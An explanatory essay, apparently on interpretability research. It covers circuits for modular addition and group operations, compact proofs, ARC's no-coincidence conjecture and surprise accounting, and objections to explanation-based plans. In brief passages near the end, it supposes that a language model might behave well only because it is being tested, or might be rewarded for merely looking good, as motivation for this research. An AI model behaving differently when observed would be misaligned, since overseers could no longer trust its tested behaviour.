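The researchers could largely control which algorithm a network learned by adding a setting that reduced the influence of attention, the only part of these networks that readily multiplies two quantities. With strong attention most networks learned the Clock, and with weak attention most learned the Pizza, which needs only absolute values. The function σ can compute these, because |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x). The switch was fairly abrupt, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. The experiment explains why a network learned one algorithm rather than the other,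 which the researchers couldn't have worked out from the weights of a single network.

However, only about 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Other networks arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. A thorough explanation of one network could therefore be wrong for another that had learned the same task equally well.

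### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a single abstract algorithm underlies the variants. This view has to account for the differences found in earlier work, where simple one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers, one-layer transformers used far fewer, and changes to the training settings led to different circuits.

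The Clock and the Pizza both place the numbers on circles, give each answer a score that contains cos(w(a+b−c)), and add up several circles so that their errors tend to cancel. Anyone who describes the networks at this level can reasonably say that they use the same algorithm. At a more detailed level, the networks differ in how they get from two points to a sum, and only this description predicts that a Pizza network will do poorly on opposite numbers. People who agree about every weight could therefore still disagree about whether the networks use one algorithm or two, depending on which level of description they choose.

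A poor choice of description can also hide a mechanism. Researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artefact of analysing the networks with frequencies suited to addition. When analysed with frequencies suited to multiplication, the same networks use only a few, and they carry out multiplication as addition.

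Logarithms use the same trick. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, adding 2 and 3 shows that their product is the fifth power, which is 5. This is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Either set of frequencies can represent all the activity in the multiplication networks, so both descriptions are accurate, but only one reveals a procedure that people can follow.

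### Two accounts of reordering

The sharpest disagreement is about networks that combine rearrangements. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways. Any two rearrangements made in succession have the same effect as some single rearrangement, which the network has to identify. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements, combined in this way, a group. The numbers from 0 to 112 with addition modulo 113 are another group, but unlike with addition, the order in which two rearrangements are made can change the result.

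Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine reorderings by multiplying matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each reordering a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the combined reordering. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate answer c. The network's score for c is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal. This sum is largest when c is correct, because the matrices then cancel and leave the identity matrix. For addition modulo 113 the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case.

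Chughtai and colleagues' main network mostly used two representations. One records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and deleting the remaining variation did no harm. The researchers could also calculate the product matrices almost exactly from the activity of the units. Deleting the part of that activity corresponding to the 4 × 4 product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

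Chughtai and colleagues analysed networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random starts for each combination. All seemed to use matrix representations of the group, but which representations they used varied with the random start. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, which would require them to have the same circuits.

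Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up for five items and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every unit responds to whole families of reorderings, called cosets. One coset contains all the reorderings that move the item in place 5 to place 1.

A unit can check whether a combined reordering belongs to this family without multiplying any matrices. The first reordering moves the item from place 5 to an intermediate place, and the network stores −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5 respectively. The second reordering moves an item from some place to place 1, and the network stores the negative of that place's number. If the two places match, the item ends up in place 1 and the numbers sum to zero. Otherwise, the sum isn't zero. The function σ discards negative sums, but a partner unit with the signs reversed detects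 them. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting place and destination, a network can identify any of the 120 reorderings.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 such networks. Removing the units that did not fit the coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. The team also predicted the effects of several experiments:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
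| Reverse the signs for both reorderings | 100% |
| Reverse the signs for only one reordering | 0% |
| Replace σ with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

The last result makes sense if the units detect zero, because the absolute value responds to positive and negative sums alike. Stander and colleagues say the matrix account doesn't predict it. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simple case of even and odd numbers of swaps.

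Chughtai and colleagues may have been able to extract the product matrices so accurately partly because the accounts overlap more than they seem to. The 25 facts about which item goes where are the entries of a 5 × 5 matrix of ones and zeros, and weighted sums of those entries give the 4 × 4 matrix. A network that had carried out all the checks would therefore contain nearly everything needed to calculate the product, whether or not it had multiplied anything. So finding the product in the units' activity shows that the information is there, but not how the network produced it.

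### A test by proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network as a shortcut to proving a minimum accuracy for it. They trained 100 networks on reorderings of five items.

The coset account correctly describes many units, but it is too incomplete to give a guarantee above 0% for any network. For example, it requires the two stored numbers to cancel when a combined reordering is in the family, but doesn't specify how far they must be from cancelling when it isn't, so the proof has to assume the worst case. The matrix account describes the units as multiplying matrices but doesn't explain how they do so with σ, and Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from it either.

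Their own account starts from a structure that both earlier teams had missed. For the 4 × 4 matrices, this structure is a set of five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. Multiplying by the matrix for a reordering swaps the arrows around. (For reorderings of four items, the arrows point to the corners of a tetrahedron.) Each unit corresponds to a pair of arrows, and a complete circuit has a unit for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs.

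In an idealised network, where all 25 pairs are present with the right weights, the score for an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one, not on which two reorderings were the input. So if the idealised network gets one input right, it gets them all right, and a proof has to check only one. The rest of the proof limits how far the real network can differ from the idealised one.

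Proofs based on this account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run a network on every input. But the guarantee was 0% for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these did not have the proposed structure, because some lacked certain pairs of arrows and others used inconsistent weights. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%. That figure somewhat overstates the account's success, because the team looked for defects after seeing which proofs had failed. Still, networks with inconsistent weights also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had left them with a worse solution.

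Wu and colleagues also proved that the numbers a unit stores for one input have the structure they described exactly when those numbers fit both earlier descriptions. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each been right about individual units, but neither group explained how the units work together.

The new account also explained a result it wasn't designed to explain. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another. The common one needs only 25 units, while the rarer one involves at least ten arrows and so needs 100. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of success fruitfulness and count it as evidence that an explanation is true.

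Proofs and experiments have opposite weaknesses. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that could not have used the coset mechanism, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those experiments is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism, although failing them would have been strong evidence against it. A high guarantee from a proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the proof was too cautious. The coset proofs guaranteed nothing, for example, even though every network the team examined fit the coset pattern.

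### Outputs and inner steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness that are at stake in such disputes. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer, for a given range of inputs. The Clock has behavioural faithfulness to a Pizza network because it gives the same answers, at least if one ignores the scores. It lacks explanatory faithfulness because a Pizza network doesn't carry out the Clock's second step.

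The second kind of faithfulness makes sense only if there is something inside the network to be faithful to, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is. On what they call the Explanatory View, a network that generalises has learned internal structures that already amount to an implicit explanation of its outputs, and the researcher's job is to extract it. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, whose predictions we trust only because of its track record. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that each network's ur-explanation is unique.

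Given an input, fixed weights produce one set of numbers at every layer, but people can describe those numbers correctly in many ways, so there may not be a unique explanation. The multiplication networks are an example, because their activity is the same whichever set of frequencies one uses to describe it.

Faithfulness alone doesn't select one description either. The list of every weight matches the activity at each layer perfectly, while the rotations match it only approximately, since 79 of the 512 units in the addition network don't closely follow the formula. To prefer the rotations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi have to say that the ideal explanation leaves out noise and keeps only learned structure. Researchers could still disagree about how much to leave out, such as whether to include the sixth frequency, which the addition network stores but hardly uses. A measure such as description length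 could settle the matter, but the result could depend on the language of the description. The ur-explanation may therefore be unique only relative to a standard that people have to choose.

### Many circuits in one network

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues reported that a single small network can have many circuits that reproduce its behaviour, and that each circuit can have many interpretations. Simpler examples of both are easy to find.

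The reordering networks show how one network can have several circuits for the same task. Stander and colleagues could remove 42 of the 128 units from a typical network without lowering its accuracy below 100%. If the remaining 86 units count as a circuit, so does that set plus any of the removed units. One reply is that units that could do the job alone don't necessarily do it alone in the intact network. When two people push a stalled car that either could have moved alone, the right explanation mentions both. Counting every sufficient circuit as a separate explanation would therefore exaggerate the number of explanations.

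Two units are enough to show how a circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a network receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its units compute p = σ(a+b) and q = σ(a+b−1), where σ(x) = max(0, x), and the network returns p − 2q. The result is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. One person might say that p detects whether at least one input is 1, that q detects whether both are, and that the network computes "at least one but not both". Another might say that p counts the ones, q detects an overflow, and the network adds modulo 2.

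Both descriptions correctly predict every output, and they are compatible, because a count above zero means that at least one input is 1. But the count describes the network's workings more faithfully. When both inputs are 1, p is 2, which makes sense if p is a count but plays no role in the other description. Faithfulness to the workings can therefore be a reason to prefer one of two interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well.

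### Translations that match anything

A more serious problem is how to compare an explanation's steps with a network's activity. Read literally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition depends on whether the two sets of numbers match. But an explanation such as "the network has now computed cos(w(a+b))" mentions one number, while the network has 512 units at that point, so comparing them requires a translation. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if there are no limits on the translation, almost any algorithm can match almost any network.

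Suppose that each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers produces a different pattern of activity in the addition network's units. A researcher wants to show that the network adds as people do, by finding the ordinary sum and subtracting 113 if necessary. She writes a dictionary that lists the ordinary sum next to each pattern, such as "115" for the pattern produced by 110 and 5, and "120" for the one produced by 112 and 8. According to her dictionary, the network always computes the ordinary sum.

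Even an experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake. If she replaces a pattern marked "115" with one marked "120", the network's answer changes from 2 to 7, as her explanation predicts. The answer changes because the new pattern came from a pair whose sum was 120. She could write a similar dictionary for a Clock, a Pizza or a lookup table. She could even find the ordinary sum in a network with random weights, as long as different pairs still produced different patterns.

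The obvious reply is that the dictionary does the adding, not the network. Researchers have several ways to prevent this:

- They can write the dictionary using some of the pairs and test it on the others. A plain list would have no entries for the new patterns, although a flexible enough translation might learn to add for itself.
- They can count the length of the dictionary as part of the explanation. With thousands of entries, hers would be far longer than a description of the rotations.
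- They can allow only simple translations, such as weighted sums of the units' activity. Nanda and colleagues' ten directions are of this kind.

These limits rule out her dictionary, but they don't guarantee that only one explanation will remain. Allowing only weighted sums assumes that networks store information in that form, so a researcher who relied on this limit could miss a mechanism that stores information differently. The limit also didn't prevent the dispute about reorderings, because a weighted sum can recover a product matrix from a network that has only checked where each item goes.

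Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest another standard, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score. The idea behind this standard counts against the dictionary, because the researcher could rewrite the entries to support some other algorithm and the dictionary would fit just as well. The account with five arrows leaves much less freedom, because leaving out some of the 25 pairs breaks the argument that every input behaves alike, which the proof depends on.

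### Several explanations or none

A network can have several valid explanations and still count as explained. Often the explanations answer different questions or give different amounts of detail. For example, "it returns remainders", "it combines rotations" and the list of weights can all be true of the addition network. Other explanations express the same facts in different terms, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The Clock and the Pizza describe different networks, so they don't conflict. They show that an explanation of one network may not apply to another, which matters to anyone who hopes to draw conclusions about large networks from small ones.

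Explanations that make incompatible claims about one network can't all be right. But a disagreement between researchers may only show that they haven't done the deciding experiment yet. The disagreement between Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues seemed deadlocked until Wu and colleagues found structure that explained what each team had seen, at least in about half of the networks.

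The hardest case would be two algorithms that passed every test under every reasonable limit on translation. There might then be no fact about which one the network was using, just as there is no fact about whether the notes C, E, G and A, played alone, are a C sixth chord or an A minor seventh. The Explanatory View would be wrong about uniqueness, but both algorithms would still correctly predict the effects of changing the network's inputs or internal activity, which a lucky fit to past outputs couldn't do.

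## Whether a learned regularity could have no explanation

A network's behaviour might have no explanation, although researchers who offer rival explanations of it agree that it has one. Training might produce brute regularities, which hold for no further reason. Researchers could then only record them and use the record to make predictions. This worry is about what training tends to produce, so it doesn't depend on the absence of a designer.

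"This regularity has no explanation" can mean that no explanation exists, that every explanation is about as long as a list of the cases, or that people couldn't follow the explanation if they had it. These are different claims. If someone fills a lookup table by rolling dice, no description of the table is much shorter than the table, but anyone can understand how it works and why it contains those numbers. But a ten-line program can behave in ways nobody can follow.

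The claim that no explanation exists is the hardest to defend, because the arithmetic always shows how a network's weights turn a particular input into a particular output. Someone who makes this claim must mean that nothing explains why the outputs form a pattern.

### Fitting without rules

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains and artificial networks both learn by "direct fit". In this account, both adjust a huge number of connections until they match a huge number of examples, and handle new cases by interpolating between old ones. Neither searches for the simple rules that may have generated the examples.

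Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. Within that range, the network predicted new points as well as the formula for the wave did. Its predictions were poor between −15 and −5 and between 5 and 15. They then trained the same kind of network on 30,000 points from a curve that followed the sine wave in the middle and a random walk, which moves up or down by chance at each step, on either side. The network predicted new points on this curve accurately too, although no simple formula describes the curve.

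The random walk is a good candidate for a brute regularity. If the network returns 0.7 when x is 12, that is because the training points near 12 happened by chance to be close to 0.7. Hasson and colleagues think much of the real world is more like this curve than like a sine wave. One face-recognition network they discuss has 140 million parameters and learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people, and they doubt that a handful of rules about faces could replace it. If a simple rule is found inside a network, Hasson and colleagues regard it as a by-product of the data that the network doesn't use to extrapolate.

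But they don't conclude that networks are inexplicable. They call networks "glass boxes" because people know the architecture, learning rule, training goal and every weight. They compare direct fit to evolution, a simple theory that explains complicated organisms without finding an elegant plan in each one. Their argument therefore supports the claim that many trained networks have no short description, but it also offers a short explanation of how those networks came about.

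Interpolation is also a poor explanation of the addition network, because a pair withheld from training has no obvious neighbours until the network has arranged the numbers on circles. If the network then interpolates on the circles, the circles are part of the explanation. Even proponents of direct fit allow for some structure of this kind. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) suggests that, with enough data, what such models learn approximates the objects and scenes that produced their images.

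### Computations that happen to work

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), makes a more radical case with models simple enough to draw. He replaces the network with a grid of black and white cells, computed row by row. The colour of each cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above, according to one of two fixed rules. Training chooses which rule applies at each place in the grid, and these choices correspond to a network's weights.

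One task is to find a grid in which a pattern that starts from a single black cell dies out after exactly 50 steps. The training program changes the rule at one random place, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats. This crude method succeeds, but different runs find different grids, and in most of them the pattern is an irregular tangle that seems to die out at the right moment by accident. Wolfram can build a simple solution by hand, with the second rule in just one well-chosen place, but training normally doesn't find it.

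He got similar results when he trained grids to compute logical functions. He could also build grids for these functions by standard engineering methods, and those were easy to follow but larger than the trained ones. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones happened to fit.

Wolfram thinks that most trained systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run every step. We could trace the steps, but we would have no higher-level account of why they give the right result. But he says that irreducible systems always contain some "pockets" of simpler behaviour. The smooth loss curves of large networks may be an example, though he doubts that such pockets will reveal much about how a network processes information.

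His models show that training can find a tangled solution when a simple one exists. The evidence that these solutions have no hidden order is weaker, because it consists mainly of how they look, and he doesn't prove that the grids are irreducible. The weights of the addition network also look patternless until someone analyses them by frequency, and the networks that multiply seemed disorderly until researchers tried a different set of frequencies.

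The tasks also matter. Lasting for exactly 50 steps requires no general method, so a grid can do it perfectly by accident. In another experiment, Wolfram trained a grid to compute a function with jumps, using only inputs that contained a single black cell. When he tried every possible input, the most common output was a blank row. The addition network, by contrast, succeeded on thousands of pairs that were not in its training data.

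The tangles also depend partly on the training method. When Wolfram started from a uniform grid and always made the single most helpful change, the program found what he calls a "mechanical" solution to the task of lasting a set number of steps. The same method got stuck on the function with jumps, so it doesn't always work, but its success on the first task suggests that some of the disorder comes from the random search.

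### Coincidences

When Wolfram says that a computation "happens" to work, he makes it sound like a coincidence. Philosophers usually define a coincidence as a combination of facts that have no common explanation, even if each fact has its own. Two friends may meet at a railway station because one is going to a wedding and the other is coming home from work, but nothing explains why they are both there. Similarly, a learned regularity would be brute in the strictest sense if the weights explained each output separately and nothing explained why the outputs formed a pattern.

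Mathematics has apparent coincidences too. The number e, the base of natural logarithms, begins 2.718281828, with the digits 1828 twice in a row. As far as anyone knows, this happens for no reason. Four random digits would repeat the previous four only once in 10,000 times, but many other patterns would have struck people just as much. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), counts such patterns by the number of bits needed to specify them. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 patterns. If each ought to hold 1% of the time, about ten should hold by chance, and nobody should expect to find reasons for those ten.

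Other patterns look like coincidences but aren't. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. The lead is small, but in a certain sense it persists however far one counts. Mathematicians' rough explanation is that the two kinds balance only if one also counts powers of primes, and the squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1. They can prove the pattern only by assuming strong versions of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

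The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates this with the digits of π. Most mathematicians believe that each digit appears 10% of the time in the long run, although nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 appeared 11% of the time, there should be some explanation for the excess, even if it fell short of a proof.

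ARC extends the principle to neural networks, since they are also mathematical objects. A trained network has a far lower loss than a network with random weights, and ARC expects the structure of the weights to contain a reason for the difference. This is very plausible for the addition network, because random guesses for its 8,900 or so withheld pairs would all be correct only about once in 2^60,000 attempts.

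### Counting surprise

ARC measures explanations by how much surprise they remove. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise in an explanation and the surprise left in the behaviour are both measured in bits. An explanation adds bits for each thing that has to "work out" for no apparent reason, and it is worthwhile if it makes the behaviour less surprising by at least as many bits.

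The example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It has two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and some connections contain a NOT, which reverses the value. A final OR gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, which is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
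|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE counts for only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, instead of 1. Noticing that the gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. The pattern of NOTs then hardly lowers the total, since it adds 15 bits and removes about 15. The pattern becomes useful once someone notices that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Together, these patterns make the two halves always output opposite values, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR always outputs TRUE.

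Surprise accounting requires an explanation of why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE, not just a short description of its outputs. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. The observation about the last gate doesn't prove that the output is always TRUE, but it removes more than half of the surprise. ARC calls such arguments heuristic explanations, and a person making one can assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. For example, someone who finds connections from early to late curve detectors in an image network can assume that no other unit cancels their effect, whereas a proof would have to rule out such cancellation.

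By this measure, a lookup table can be a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. One could then call a regularity brute to the extent that even its best explanation uses as many bits as it saves. Bruteness in this sense is a matter of degree, and a brute regularity can still have an explanation, though not a short one.

ARC also suggests comparing the total surprise of an explanation with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This comparison helps distinguish Wolfram's grids from the addition network. If one random grid in a thousand lasted for exactly 50 steps, the search itself could account for the roughly 10 bits of surprise in finding one. Training selected the addition network for right answers to about 3,830 pairs, which amount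 to some 26,000 bits, but the finished network's right answers amount to about 87,000 bits. The difference is a strong reason to look for something in the network besides stored answers.

The number of bits depends on what one treats as random. Counting 1 bit for the final OR assumes that every gate is either AND or OR. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if all had been equally likely, noticing the OR would have added 4 bits. Nobody has a standard way to make this choice for circuits, let alone for trained networks, so surprise accounting has much the same weakness as description length.

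### The no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC has proposed a precise version for reversible circuits. A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into another string of the same length and never gives two different inputs the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit on strings of 3n bits. The property P(C) holds if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

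The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a checking program V for which all of the following are true:

- V receives a reversible circuit C with 3n input and output bits and a string of advice, and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of what it receives.
- For every circuit C that has the property P, there is a string of advice, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
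- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such string exists.

The advice serves as an explanation. For example, if a circuit just flips every bit, the advice could be that fact, since an input that ends in zeros must then give an output that ends in ones.

P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit without such structure. Suppose n is 20, so about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, as researchers believe sufficiently deep random circuits do, each of these inputs has about one chance in a million of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. About a million of them should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly 10^(−455,000). The layout ARC suggests for random circuits allows fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so even someone who checked them all shouldn't expect to find one that satisfies P by luck.

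ARC chose this property after simpler ones failed. Its first attempt used the property that a circuit always outputs 1. But many random circuits do that anyway, and V could have done well by trying a few random inputs, which would have shown that "always 1" fits without explaining why.

With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. It would mean, among other things, that every logical formula that can't be true has a reasonably short proof that it can't. With 99%, V can accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose that a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and shuffles the rest. On average, one setting of the shuffled bits will break the rule, whatever the first n bits are, and the chance that none does is about 37%. V has to accept this structure as a reason, although most circuits with it don't have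 the property. An explanation in ARC's sense can therefore make a fact unsurprising without making it probable.

The evidence for the conjecture is mostly intuitive. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that small circuits with the property, generated in one particular way, had very obvious structure. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms.

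If the conjecture is true, every reversible circuit with property P has it for a reason, provided that whatever advice makes V accept counts as a reason. ARC concedes that it might not, since the advice needn't point to any recognisable structure. Trained networks also aren't reversible circuits, and low loss is a different property from P, so applying the conjecture's conclusion to them would still require the informal principle.

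The conjecture also puts little limit on the length of the advice and doesn't require that people be able to understand it. If the advice were as long as the square of the number of weights, a network with a billion weights could need 10^18 bits. ARC believes that the length can be nearly proportional to the size of the circuit, but that would still mean billions of bits. ARC hopes to give the explanations to programs that estimate how often a network will do something dangerous, rather than to people. So ARC could be right that there is a reason for what a large network does even if Wolfram is right that nobody will ever be able to tell the story of how it works.

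The conjecture also wouldn't show how to find the advice. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that, given a formal definition of explanation and a way to check explanations, finding them would be an ordinary search problem that people could plausibly solve. ARC doesn't yet have that definition.

ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture is false. That might be too hasty, because a few strange circuits could refute a claim about all circuits without resembling anything that training produces. In *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems, but not in general. Networks that generalise may well be compressible.

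### Facts a network only records

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (David Matolcsi, 2025) presents the most detailed objections to ARC's plans. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical. He doubts the no-coincidence principle even in mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC is more or less committed to saying that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

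He worries more about what he calls empirical regularities. If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, it continues with "Obama". One could explain this by the election of 2008, the events that led to it, and so on back to the Big Bang, but none of that history is in the network. Within the network, it is just a fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

This regularity is brute only relative to the network, in the way that an entry in a telephone book is brute relative to the book. The training data explain why the network learned it, and the weights explain how the network produces it. It is hard to decide which regularities to treat as brute. Suppose a language model behaves well in every test of its behavior. If researchers accept this as one more fact learned from the data, they won't find out whether the model behaves well only because it is being tested.

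A preference for short explanations can also mislead researchers. Suppose a network uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but contains nothing that connects them. Newton's law of gravity would unify these facts and might shorten the explanation, but it would describe the network incorrectly. A program searching for explanations could waste all its resources discovering physics that the network never learned. Matolcsi suggests that explanations may have to be limited to what the network itself "knows", but he isn't sure that this makes sense.

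One reply is that this problem already arises in gradient descent, which has to store "Obama" as a separate fact while compressing other facts into something more general, without labels to distinguish the two kinds. A search for explanations might reuse that division. But training only has to represent whatever lowers the loss, whereas ARC's explanations also have to reveal hidden motives that may not affect the loss.

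When a network searches the web or runs other programs, its success depends partly on things outside it. Explaining why it answers questions correctly from a web search would require explaining why the websites it reads are reliable.

In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls that outsiders often asked him within minutes what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and that he couldn't answer. He puts the chance that ARC's full plan will work at about zero, while his former colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. He objects mainly to that plan, which requires explaining nearly everything important about very large networks. His objections apply less strongly to explaining a particular regularity, such as how a network adds.

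### Estimates without samples

In 2025, ARC adopted a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network design and any degree of precision, there is a "mechanistic" method of estimation that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks of that design with random weights. *Low probability estimation* (2025) suggests that the principle could lead to a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

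Roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. ARC gives an example in a research update online by June 2026. Suppose we score each number up to 2^30 as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average score. If we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic method might start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that we can't infer one number's score from another's. It then counts only the surplus of 40 it has found and gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate may be terrible, but ARC expects the error to have a reason that one could add to the method.

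The difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation is close to the difference between fit and explanation. Sampling extends a pattern from observed cases to the rest, while a mechanistic estimate has to come from an account of what produces those cases.

The update reports that for a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered network, ARC has a method that calculates the average output from the weights more efficiently than sampling does. But this holds on average for random weights, and networks with random weights haven't learned anything. To handle trained networks, the method would also need advice about the structure that training has added. The update says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

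ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some form of compression. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why it isn't enough for a description to be short. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed could in principle specify the whole network, but using that program would mean rerunning the training. The update suggests that one may need a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

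Even a short and usable reason could be impossible to find from the weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. A network scrambled this way would still work for a reason, but someone with only the finished weights could fit its behavior and not explain it. ARC therefore wants to watch the structure form during training.

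The update also partly answers Matolcsi. Nobody can work out from a network's weights how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so researchers have to measure it. ARC accepts sampling for facts like this because nature hasn't adapted to mislead researchers. It doesn't accept sampling for the network's own behaviour, because training may have rewarded the network for merely looking good. This distinction is clearer between the world and the network than between facts within the network. For example, GPT-2 tends to follow "Barack" with "Obama" because training turned a fact about the world into a fact about the weights. ARC says it has spent very little time on concrete problems about real data.

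## Whether interpretability needs explanation or only prediction

ARC looks for explanations because it doesn't trust a network's good record to continue. A hospital that uses a network to sort patients might be content with the record. The argument that it shouldn't be runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to judge how a network will behave in conditions that nobody has tested.
2. A record of the network's past behaviour supports forecasts only for conditions like those in the record.
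3. An account of why a regularity holds shows when it will stop holding.
4. So people need such an account as well as a good record.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual example, a project from the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of program to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The score is the probability that a program assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

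A less accurate program produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true of the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home, where they would have been in much more danger.

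The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have done well because of extra care. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

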